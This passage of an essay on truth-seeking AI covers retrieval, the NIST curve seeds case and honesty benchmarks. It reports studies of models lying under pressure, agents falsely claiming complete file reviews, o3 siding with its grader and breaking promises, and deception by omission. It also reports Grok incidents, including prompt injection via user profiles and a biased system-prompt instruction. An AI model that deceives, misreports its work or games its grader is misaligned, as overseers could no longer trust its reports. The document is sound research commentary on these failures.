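A model that searches for documents before answering can use facts it never learned or has forgotten. This should help most with exact details, such as quotations, case numbers and lists of authors. Reynolds predicts that training on text preserves the usual form of these details better than the details themselves, which fits the long history of models inventing plausible references.

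The benefit of retrieval can be large, as it was in Ackermann and Emanuilov's test on American rivers. But checking an answer against a retrieved document shows only that the answer agrees with the document.

Search can fail even when it appears to work. The search program's index may be out of date. The program may split a document in two and retrieve only the half without a crucial exception. It may also retrieve a passage because the wording resembles the question, although the passage is about something else.

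A citation makes some of these errors easier to catch. Suppose an assistant cites a laboratory report for its claim about the 3.2 mg of lead. A reader who opens the report may find that it concerns another sample, or that the figure in it is 32 mg. If it does give 3.2 mg for the right sample, the citation supports the claim. The laboratory could still have made a mistake, and to find that out somebody would have to test the sample again. (If the document is itself the subject, as when a lawyer asks what a contract requires her client to pay, agreement with it may be all she needs.)

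Expert judgment comes last in the table because it depends so much on what evidence the expert has. A chemist who has just run the assay is reporting a measurement, but one who guesses from looking at the paint is not much better placed than the language model, though she may have a better idea of how unsure to be. Experts do find errors that nobody else would. In 1993, one of the mathematicians checking Wiles's first attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem found a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

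People often rely on experts because there is no time for anything better. On 3 July 1988 the captain of the American warship *Vincennes* had a few minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a fighter about to attack. It was an airliner, and the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, had ChatGPT 4 read parts of the official report on the incident and rate how well various claims about the aircraft fitted together. He compared its ratings with those a human expert had prepared for an earlier model of the captain's decision, and preferred ChatGPT's in the four cases where the two sets differed most. This suggests that AI can do some of an expert's work, though his preference is only one expert's judgment. The ratings alone also can't show which kind of aircraft was approaching.

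### A worked case: the seeds of the NIST curves

A computation recently settled where certain numbers in a widely used cryptographic standard came from, and its result differed from what an expert remembered.

In 2000 NIST, the American standards agency, published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which people use to prove that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The main ones have the form

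*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a fixed prime number. To get *b*, the designers started from an arbitrary 160-bit number called a seed and put it through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the result. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. If it secretly knew how to break some rare kind of curve, it could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve of that kind. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, so the suspicion was not absurd.

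The best available account came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had generated the seeds. When the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked about them in 2014, Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence. He thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him, but both he and Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, had forgotten the exact words.

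Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find what the seeds came from, or three times as much if the winner gave the money to charity. A guess was easy to test, because anyone could hash a sentence and compare the result with the seeds. But thousands of failed guesses did not show that Solinas was wrong, because the right sentence might not have been tried yet. Valsorda warned in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* that human memory is "notoriously fallible" and that some of the details might be wrong.

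In October 2026 an internal version of Claude found the answer in under half an hour. Owen (2026) summarises the method in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Claude set aside the story about the sentence and guessed that the software had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s. It then noticed that some seeds for a related family of curves had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, but one common generator always produces such a zero. That generator can be run backwards, so Claude worked back from the seeds to the numbers that had started it, which were clock times.

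Valsorda wrote his own program to check the claim. For P-256, one of the most widely used curves, the steps are:

1. Start the generator with 871696354, which is the number of seconds from the beginning of 1970 to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
2. Take its output 20 bytes at a time, and treat each block as a possible seed.
3. Reject the blocks that do not give a valid curve.

The 1,842nd block is the seed that NIST published. The same procedure with other clock times gives the seeds of the other four main curves.

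A coincidence is practically impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If we allow 10,000 blocks for each second, the procedure can produce about 630 billion (roughly 2³⁹) of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The probability that a single unrelated seed would be among them is about 2⁻¹²¹, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

Solinas's account was probably honest but false. He gave the wrong method, though the year was right for at least most of the seeds. The recomputation meets Reynolds's requirements unusually well. The published seeds carried information about what happened in 1997, and a single wrong digit would have exposed a mistake. Anyone can repeat the check without trusting Anthropic, Valsorda or the NSA.

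It also limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit a hypothetical class of weak curves, using 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed, or about 10²¹ alternatives. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, supposes that the NSA could choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That gives 63 million × 16, or about a billion alternatives, which is only 30 bits and so rules out the technique.

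This does not prove that the curves are secure, because a weakness in all elliptic curves would affect these too, wherever the seeds came from. Confidence that no such weakness exists still rests largely on the judgment of cryptographers, who have been looking for one for more than 25 years. It is also unclear why the program skipped about half of the seeds that seem to have been suitable, including the 876th block in the run that produced P-256. Valsorda suggests that a bug or an extra step might be responsible, but he has found no explanation that fits well.

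### Claims that no check will reach soon

The seeds could be traced only because they preserved evidence of the program that produced them. If Solinas had rolled dice and thrown away his notes, his recollection might have been the only evidence. Most past events leave less evidence than the seeds did. Suppose two engineers disagree about what one of them said in a corridor in 1997. There is a fact about what he said, but unless a letter or diary turns up, an AI can only weigh their accounts and report how uncertain it is.

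Forecasts of distant outcomes are also hard to check because events may take too long to settle them. Suppose one AI estimates the chance of a certain kind of catastrophe at 1% a year and another estimates it at 0.1%. The probability of a century without a catastrophe is 37% if the first is right and 90% if the second is right, so even a hundred years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Developers can test both systems on questions that events will settle sooner, but they have to assume that skill at those questions carries over to distant outcomes.

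Contested evaluations may have no later outcome to check them against. Huntsman uses language models to extract the main claims from an argument and rate how well each pair fits together. A program then divides the claims into an accepted set and a rejected set. A division scores better for separating conflicting claims and worse for separating claims that agree. Swapping the two sets doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't show which set to accept. Huntsman would use an established fact to decide where there is one, and otherwise leave the choice to the user.

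One of his examples is Thucydides' account of the debate in which Athens demanded the surrender of the small island of Melos. The program put most of the Athenian claims in one set and most of the Melian claims in the other. But it put the Athenian warning that hope is risky in the Melian set, and the Melian warning that aggression would make Athens new enemies in the Athenian set. Athens conquered Melos in 416 BCE and lost its war with Sparta about a decade later. Those outcomes bear on both warnings, but they don't settle whether Athens had any right to attack.

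## Measurements of whether accurate models are honest

Checking an answer against the world can show that it is true, but not that the model would still have given it if a false answer had been rewarded more. A model could know every fact in an encyclopedia and still claim to have read a file it never opened. Most measurements so far suggest that developers can't count on gains in accuracy to remove most deception.

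### What truthfulness scores measure

Researchers have often measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. At first, larger models did worse on it because they repeated more misconceptions. Later models, which were even larger, did better, and this could look like progress on safety.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether such scores measure anything beyond general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as school maths and medical exams, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. Each model's capability score was a weighted sum of these results, with weights chosen to make the scores vary most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test,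 and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

For TruthfulQA, the correlation was 81.2%, about the same as the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. So a company can probably raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then present the result as a safety improvement. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

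A higher TruthfulQA score is still good for users, since the model repeats fewer misconceptions, but it doesn't measure whether the model states what it believes. A model that learns more facts will score higher even if it is just as willing to lie as before. Capability also doesn't improve everything that people call truthfulness. Its correlation with resistance to sycophancy was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to repeat the answer a user preferred more often.

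Whether accurate models are better calibrated depends on the measure. On a broad exam, the models' Brier scores correlated 95.5% with their accuracy, while their calibration error, the gap between their confidence and how often they were right, correlated only 20.1%. As the rain forecasts showed, the Brier score rewards knowing the answer as well as knowing how sure to be. Someone who compares different models by Brier score alone may therefore mistake greater knowledge for better calibration.

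Researchers still use TruthfulQA, and no single test has replaced it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists SimpleQA and HalluLens among the newer tests of factual accuracy. Another test, AA-Omniscience, adds a penalty for wrong answers. Developers also test for narrower failures. Anthropic reported separately on Claude Mythos Preview's factual errors, its handling of questions with false premises, and its input hallucinations, in which a model invents the contents of a missing file or claims to have a tool it lacks. Anthropic also reported how honest the model was under pressure, which needs a different kind of test.

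### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

To measure honesty, a researcher has to find out what the model believes, give it a reason to say something else, and compare the two answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this with 1,500 examples written with human help. Each example concerns a fact that people can verify, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

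The researchers first put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement for somebody who would benefit from a lower figure. They then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, with two further questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model works out which answer the model commits to in each reply, and a program compares them. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is true. If it evades the question or has no consistent belief, the program does not record a lie.

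*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure, including asking a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to make up statistics, and to stand by a falsehood it has already told.

In early 2025, none of the models for which Ren and colleagues reported results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Of the ten models whose lie rates they listed, Grok 2 lied most often, at 63.0%, even though its developer had promised a truth-seeking AI. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. In an online summary, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers add that other versions of their honesty score gave weaker correlations. They are confident that honesty did not improve with scale, but not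 that it got worse.

There is some evidence that the test detects real lies. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been truthful, its replies agreed with the test's results 83.6% of the time. But the test treats whatever answer a model gives without pressure as its belief. If a model always gives a popular falsehood because it expects people to like it, the test will record a mistaken belief and no lie. Much of the pressure comes from instructions, so a model that writes a false press statement may be obeying its operator more than pursuing its own goal. The model is still dishonest, but training it to refuse such requests might not stop it from lying about its own conduct.

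### Newer models

Scores on MASK have since risen substantially. Claude Mythos Preview was honest in 95.4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 89.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results. Very capable models can therefore do well on this test. But *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which ran a test of the same design, found that honesty differed widely even among models of similar size and accuracy. This suggests that honesty depends on how developers train the models.

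Honesty can also fall from one model to the next. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model in the world at its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it thinks the falsehood will do little harm. Yet it is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task, so a developer who measured only one of these kinds of honesty would be misled about the other.

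It is especially important for AI agents to be honest about the work they have done, because people often see only an agent's final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files, for instance to audit the code of a billing service. All the files fitted into each model's working memory, and nobody pressured the models to lie. The researchers compared each agent's report with a record of what it had read.

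In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file entirely, although a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In just over half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5%, the report did not mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. When their reviews were incomplete, the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were not significantly less misleading than the others.

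These false claims may not be lies. An agent might write "I reviewed every file" because reports usually include such a sentence, which would make the claim more like a hallucination. But a lack of information wouldn't explain the error, because the agent already has the record of what it read.

### Models that side with their grader

One possible reason for such behaviour is that reinforcement learning rewards answers that satisfy the grader, the program or model that scores them. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will usually get a high score, and so will a model whose only goal is a high score. The two will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

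*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model sides with its grader over its developers, by changing what it believes each of them prefers. Two copies of a model are each trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The other learns the reverse. If both copies then tend to use the quotation marks they were taught the grader prefers, the model sides with its grader.

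They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, the users or an invented EU law. The versions differed much less when two of those three conflicted with each other. This suggests that the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any documents they read.

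In another experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing, and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
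|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have seemed fairly trustworthy in a test that included only this condition. A second experiment, in which a model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

These were unfinished versions of an older model, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of the coding tests. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for the results. If they are right, rewarding a model for true statements may teach it to say whatever the grader will accept as true. The same danger arises in eliciting latent knowledge, where a model can learn to report what people would conclude instead of what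 it has worked out.

### Reading truth from a model's internal states

If behaviour can't reveal what a model is aiming at, its internal activity might. While a model processes a statement, its activity at a given point is a long list of numbers, *h*. A common kind of probe turns this list into a probability that the statement is true:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

Here *w*·*h* is the sum of each number in *h* multiplied by its weight in *w*, and *b* is a constant. Using statements they know to be true or false, researchers adjust *w* and *b* until the probe gives high probabilities to the true statements and low probabilities to the false ones.

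Shi and colleagues cite research suggesting that models may represent the right answer internally even when they output a false one. A probe of those representations could then detect some of the falsehoods. Højmark and colleagues describe related evidence from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed the corresponding activity in Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was apparently using that information. These results concern graders rather than truth in general, but they show that a model's internal activity can contain relevant information missing from its output.

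The main worry about truth probes is that they may track something that only correlates with truth. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements, and popular opinion is right about 980 of them. A probe that detected popular opinion would score 98% but get all 20 misconceptions wrong. Those errors would matter most, because a truth-seeking AI is supposed to help where most people are mistaken.

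A researcher can check for this by testing the probe on statements whose truth is unrelated to their popularity. But she first has to think of popularity as a possible explanation, and there are many other properties to rule out. When Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on comparisons between numbers and tested it on comments about politics, it sorted the comments more by political leaning than by accuracy. Training it on political statements too might have helped, but it could still have failed on another subject. On questions that nobody can answer independently, there may be no way to tell whether the probe has failed.

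Even a perfect probe would reveal only what the model represents as true. A developer could use it to tell whether an answer is honest (its column in the table of truthful and honest answers), but would still have to check the answer against the world to tell whether it is true (its row).

Researchers can also push a model's activity in a direction associated with honesty. Ren and colleagues trained two old Llama models this way for the MASK test. The models' honesty scores rose by 6.6% and 13.1%, but the models still told many lies. Even if the method succeeded, that would not prove that the direction represents truth, because it might represent a cautious or candid manner that happens to make lies less common.

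### Deceiving with true statements

A system that never states a falsehood can still deceive people. Suppose the drug manufacturer's sales agent wants a hospital to believe that a new drug works. The company has run 20 trials, and 5 showed a benefit. The agent describes those 5 accurately and doesn't mention the other 15.

We can calculate how badly this misleads a doctor who thinks the 5 trials are the only ones. Suppose a trial shows a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, and she starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely. Each successful trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by four, and each unsuccessful one divides them by four.

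| What the doctor hears about | Odds that the drug works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 successful trials | 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| All 20 trials | 4⁵ / 4¹⁵, or 1 to 1,048,576 | about 0.0001% |

Every sentence the agent wrote corresponds to the facts, so a program that checked each one against the trial records would pass them all, even though the doctor forms a false belief. To detect the deception, the program would have to work out what a reader is likely to conclude from the whole message and check whether that conclusion is true.

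Judging omissions is harder than checking sentences, because someone has to decide which facts the message should have included. Jones and Bergen suspect that there may be no clear line between honest persuasion and manipulation when someone selects facts to support a case. Researchers also disagree about whether to count omissions. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) includes biased presentation and failing to acknowledge known information in its definition of deception, but MASK excludes omissions by design.

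Few tests look for this kind of deception. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested for false content, but only 18% tested for omissions. Three touched on statements that are true but misleading, and none focused on them. Shi and colleagues suggest that every test of factual claims should be paired with one that checks whether the model reported all the relevant facts and framed them fairly.

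*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could mislead others without saying anything false. Four AI agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which earns an agent 2 points if it is alone there and less if it shares. An agent that chooses the fourth, the death room, loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. The informed agent isn't instructed to deceive, but it is told that its information is secret and that it should maximise its score.

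The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs, but the researchers classified it as making a false statement about a room's safety or its own knowledge in only one run. It usually either kept quiet or suggested that another agent take the death room, though some of these runs may also have contained false statements. A question such as "Why don't you take the room on the left?" has no truth condition for a checker to test.

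More capable models did no better. Claude Sonnet 5 was deceptive in 59% of its runs, and the more capable Opus 5 and Fable 5 were deceptive in all of theirs. In the GPT-5.6 family, the rate was 6% for Terra and 90% for the more capable Sol. These figures depend on a broad definition that counts silence as deception, and they come from a game, where many people would accept bluffing. They don't establish that the same models would let a person walk into danger 73% of the time.

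When the researchers told every agent that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. They suspect this was because the other agents began to ask who knew. The informed agent then had to reveal the information or deny having it, and runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42. Similarly, a doctor who asks the sales agent how many trials the company ran makes it harder for the agent to mislead her with true statements alone. If the agent falsely answers "five", anyone who checks the trial records will catch the lie.

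Training can also reduce deception by silence. Casey and colleagues took a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, which was deceptive in 86% of its runs, and pushed its internal activity in a direction linked to honesty that other researchers had found using quite different tests. The strongest push reduced deception to 0%, so the direction evidently captured something more general than the tests it came from. Training the model to be honest, without any push, reduced deception to 6%. But honesty seems to have made the model do worse in the game. It got a food room to itself in 80% of runs before the push and in only 27% after the strongest one, so a developer who rewarded it only for points might well train the honesty away again.

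## Grok, disinformation and truth requirements in public use

xAI built Grok under the truth-seeking label, and no other widely used chatbot has that history. Grok also answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can see its mistakes. Its record since 2024 is the nearest thing to a field trial of the proposal, although a messy one.

### Grok's record

In November 2024 Grok named Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation and cited his false claims about elections and health, according to OECD's *Grok AI Labels Elon Musk a Major Misinformation Spreader* (2024). Three months later, users who read Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee, who he said had changed the prompt without asking anyone.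 xAI removed the instruction after people complained.

That instruction damaged Grok's inquiry by hiding evidence for one particular conclusion. A test of honesty would probably have missed this, because Grok could have followed the instruction without stating anything it believed to be false.

In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI attributed both to an unauthorised change to the prompt, and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so the public could check them.

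The worst episode came in July. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how xAI had just told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Late on 7 July, xAI installed an update, and for the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first responded that it would block hate speech before Grok posted it and that it "is training only truth-seeking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

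xAI and Musk then gave different explanations. xAI's was that the update had accidentally restored some old instructions, which made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was replying to. It deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The company blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk first said that Grok had been too compliant with its users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative quotes. Both accounts may be right, since a bad instruction does more damage in a model that has learned a lot of bad text. But they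 call for different remedies. If Musk is right, a better prompt would only hide the trouble.

The same week, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, it searched for Musk's posts. According to xAI, as quoted by Willison (2025), Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI and should find out what xAI or Musk thought. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompt to demand "independent analysis", and added that consulting Musk's views was wrong for a truth-seeking AI. If xAI's account is correct, Grok deferred to its owner without being told to, a little like the versions of o3 that sided with their grader.

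Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. According to Masnick and Bode, the remedy Musk offered was that such users would "suffer consequences". A number of people have sued the company. A requirement to state only truths would hardly have helped, because the victims' main complaint isn't that the pictures are inaccurate.

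In March 2026 Grok made factual errors about a strike that had hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February. When users asked it to identify the footage, it attributed the videos to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and photographs of the victims' graves to Jakarta, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). At other times it gave a different account of the same photographs. These errors were probably ordinary hallucinations, but they would have been very useful to anyone who wanted to deny the strike. Grok had made similar mistakes the year before, as DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents.

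In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) reports that users had put the claims in their own profiles and provoked Grok into repeating them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) gives Grok's own explanation, which is prompt injection, or planting text that a model will treat as an instruction. That is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own failure may be another guess.

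### Grok beside other chatbots

Grok has done very badly in some comparisons. Grok 2 had the highest lie rate that the MASK researchers listed. For *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. Grok 3 got 94% of its answers wrong, and the best tool, Perplexity, got 37% wrong.

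Other studies make Grok look fairly normal. In Kalai and colleagues' test of factual questions, Grok 4 got as many answers right as GPT-5. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok is this true?*, studied what happens when people on X ask a chatbot to check a post. On 100 posts that professionals had also checked, Grok agreed with the professionals about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%. The professionals agreed with each other only 64% of the time, so the chatbots' rates are less poor than they sound. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about fakes and false claims circulating online. More than one chatbot repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published a correction.

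Grok has also often contradicted Musk, for example on immigration, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* observes.

We can't conclude from Grok's case that truth-seeking AI has failed. Nobody outside xAI knows how much Grok's training rewarded truth. According to xAI, several of the incidents came from instructions that were unrelated to truth or worked against it. Grok also reads and answers posts on X, where strangers compete to make it misbehave. Because its answers are public, people hear about failures that might go unnoticed in a private chat. To find out how the goal of truth affects behavior, xAI would have to train two copies of a model, reward only one for truth, and give both the same prompts and users.

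Although Grok is only one case, it shows that calling an AI truth-seeking, and perhaps sincerely wanting it to be, is not enough to make it accurate or safe. It also shows how much a chatbot's answers depend on whoever writes its prompt. One employee could apparently change which evidence was used by a chatbot with millions of users, and the public found out only because the prompt was open to inspection.

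### Whether accurate chatbots would persuade less

If a developer made a chatbot truthful, any reduction in disinformation would depend partly on whether chatbots need falsehoods to persuade people.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, *Science*) is the largest study of this. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue added up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods worked mainly by getting models to put more information into the conversation. Where they made a model more persuasive,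 they also tended to make it less accurate.

That last result has two possible explanations. Falsehoods may persuade better than truths, because the speaker can invent whatever the argument needs. Or a model that generates as many factual claims as possible may run out of accurate ones, so that the errors are only a by-product. A truthful model would be much less persuasive if the first explanation is right, but only slightly less if the second is, provided it had enough true facts to use.

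*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second reading. In the study, models argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Among 2,306 Americans, talking with a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points towards him, although the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opponents were about 10 points. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. The two groups of American voters differed in many ways, so their results don't cleanly compare the effects of truth and falsehood. Still, it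 seems that a model can move people a good deal without lying.

That is good news if the model's side is right. If it isn't, a truthful model can still select its facts, as the drug manufacturer's sales agent did, so a rule against false statements would take away only a propagandist's worst material.

### Whether chatbots can correct false beliefs

The same ability can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and say why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2% of them true, 0.8%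 misleading and none false.

This is probably the best evidence that truthful AI could reduce disinformation as well as avoid adding to it. But the effect was an average reduction in confidence, and most participants still believed their theory to some degree. They had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas a convinced believer outside one has to choose to ask a chatbot that will disagree.

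Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.6 million requests in English for Grok or Perplexity to check a post on X within about seven months of 2025. They also found that reading a chatbot's verdict improved people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok. A chatbot's partisan reputation may therefore keep some people from believing it even when it is right.

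### Planted sources and unconstrained models

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat disinformation without intending to mislead anyone. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read these sites, and NewsGuard suspects they are mainly meant for AI. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33% of their answers.

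Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. Only 5% of the answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to a Pravda site. They think chatbots cite the network mainly when reliable outlets have written little about the subject. The two results differ partly because NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to push, and some of its questions assumed the story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, propaganda works best on chatbots when nobody else has covered the story, and serious newspapers can counter it by publishing the facts.

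Domestic politics has a milder version of the same problem. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who wrote in Politico magazine in September 2026 that leading chatbots cite partisan websites and so give voters "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". Such a summary could be partisan even if every sentence in it were true.

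A developer who wants a truthful model therefore has to decide which sources it should trust. xAI's instruction to presume that the media are biased was one such decision, and a list of approved newspapers would be another, but the correspondence theory supports neither. A developer could instead check how often each source has been right about questions that have since been settled, though an overall record is a poor guide to a source that is accurate on sport and unreliable on war.

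None of this restrains people who want to spread falsehoods. A propagandist who finds that one model refuses to write a fake news story can switch to another, or download a model and train the refusals out of it. He need not lose much persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial one. Truthful chatbots protect the people who consult them, but they do less for someone who reads a forged story on social media and never asks a chatbot about it.

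### Facts that change: the 2026 election test

Voting rules are in most respects an easy case for a truth-seeking AI. There is a fact about when registration closes, an official has usually published it, and neither party disputes it. But the rules differ between places and change from one election to the next.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions. NPR reported the results on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date. 5.9% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

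Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten; Grok was not tested. If errors were independent, a voter who asked five questions would have an 87% chance of getting at least one such answer from Claude and a 41% chance from ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving deadlines that are too early. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website.

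Claude models have scored well on tests of honesty under pressure, so a model's honesty evidently doesn't stop it from giving a voter an outdated deadline. It would help if the model could look up the election office's current page, and if it routinely sent voters there when the lookup failed.

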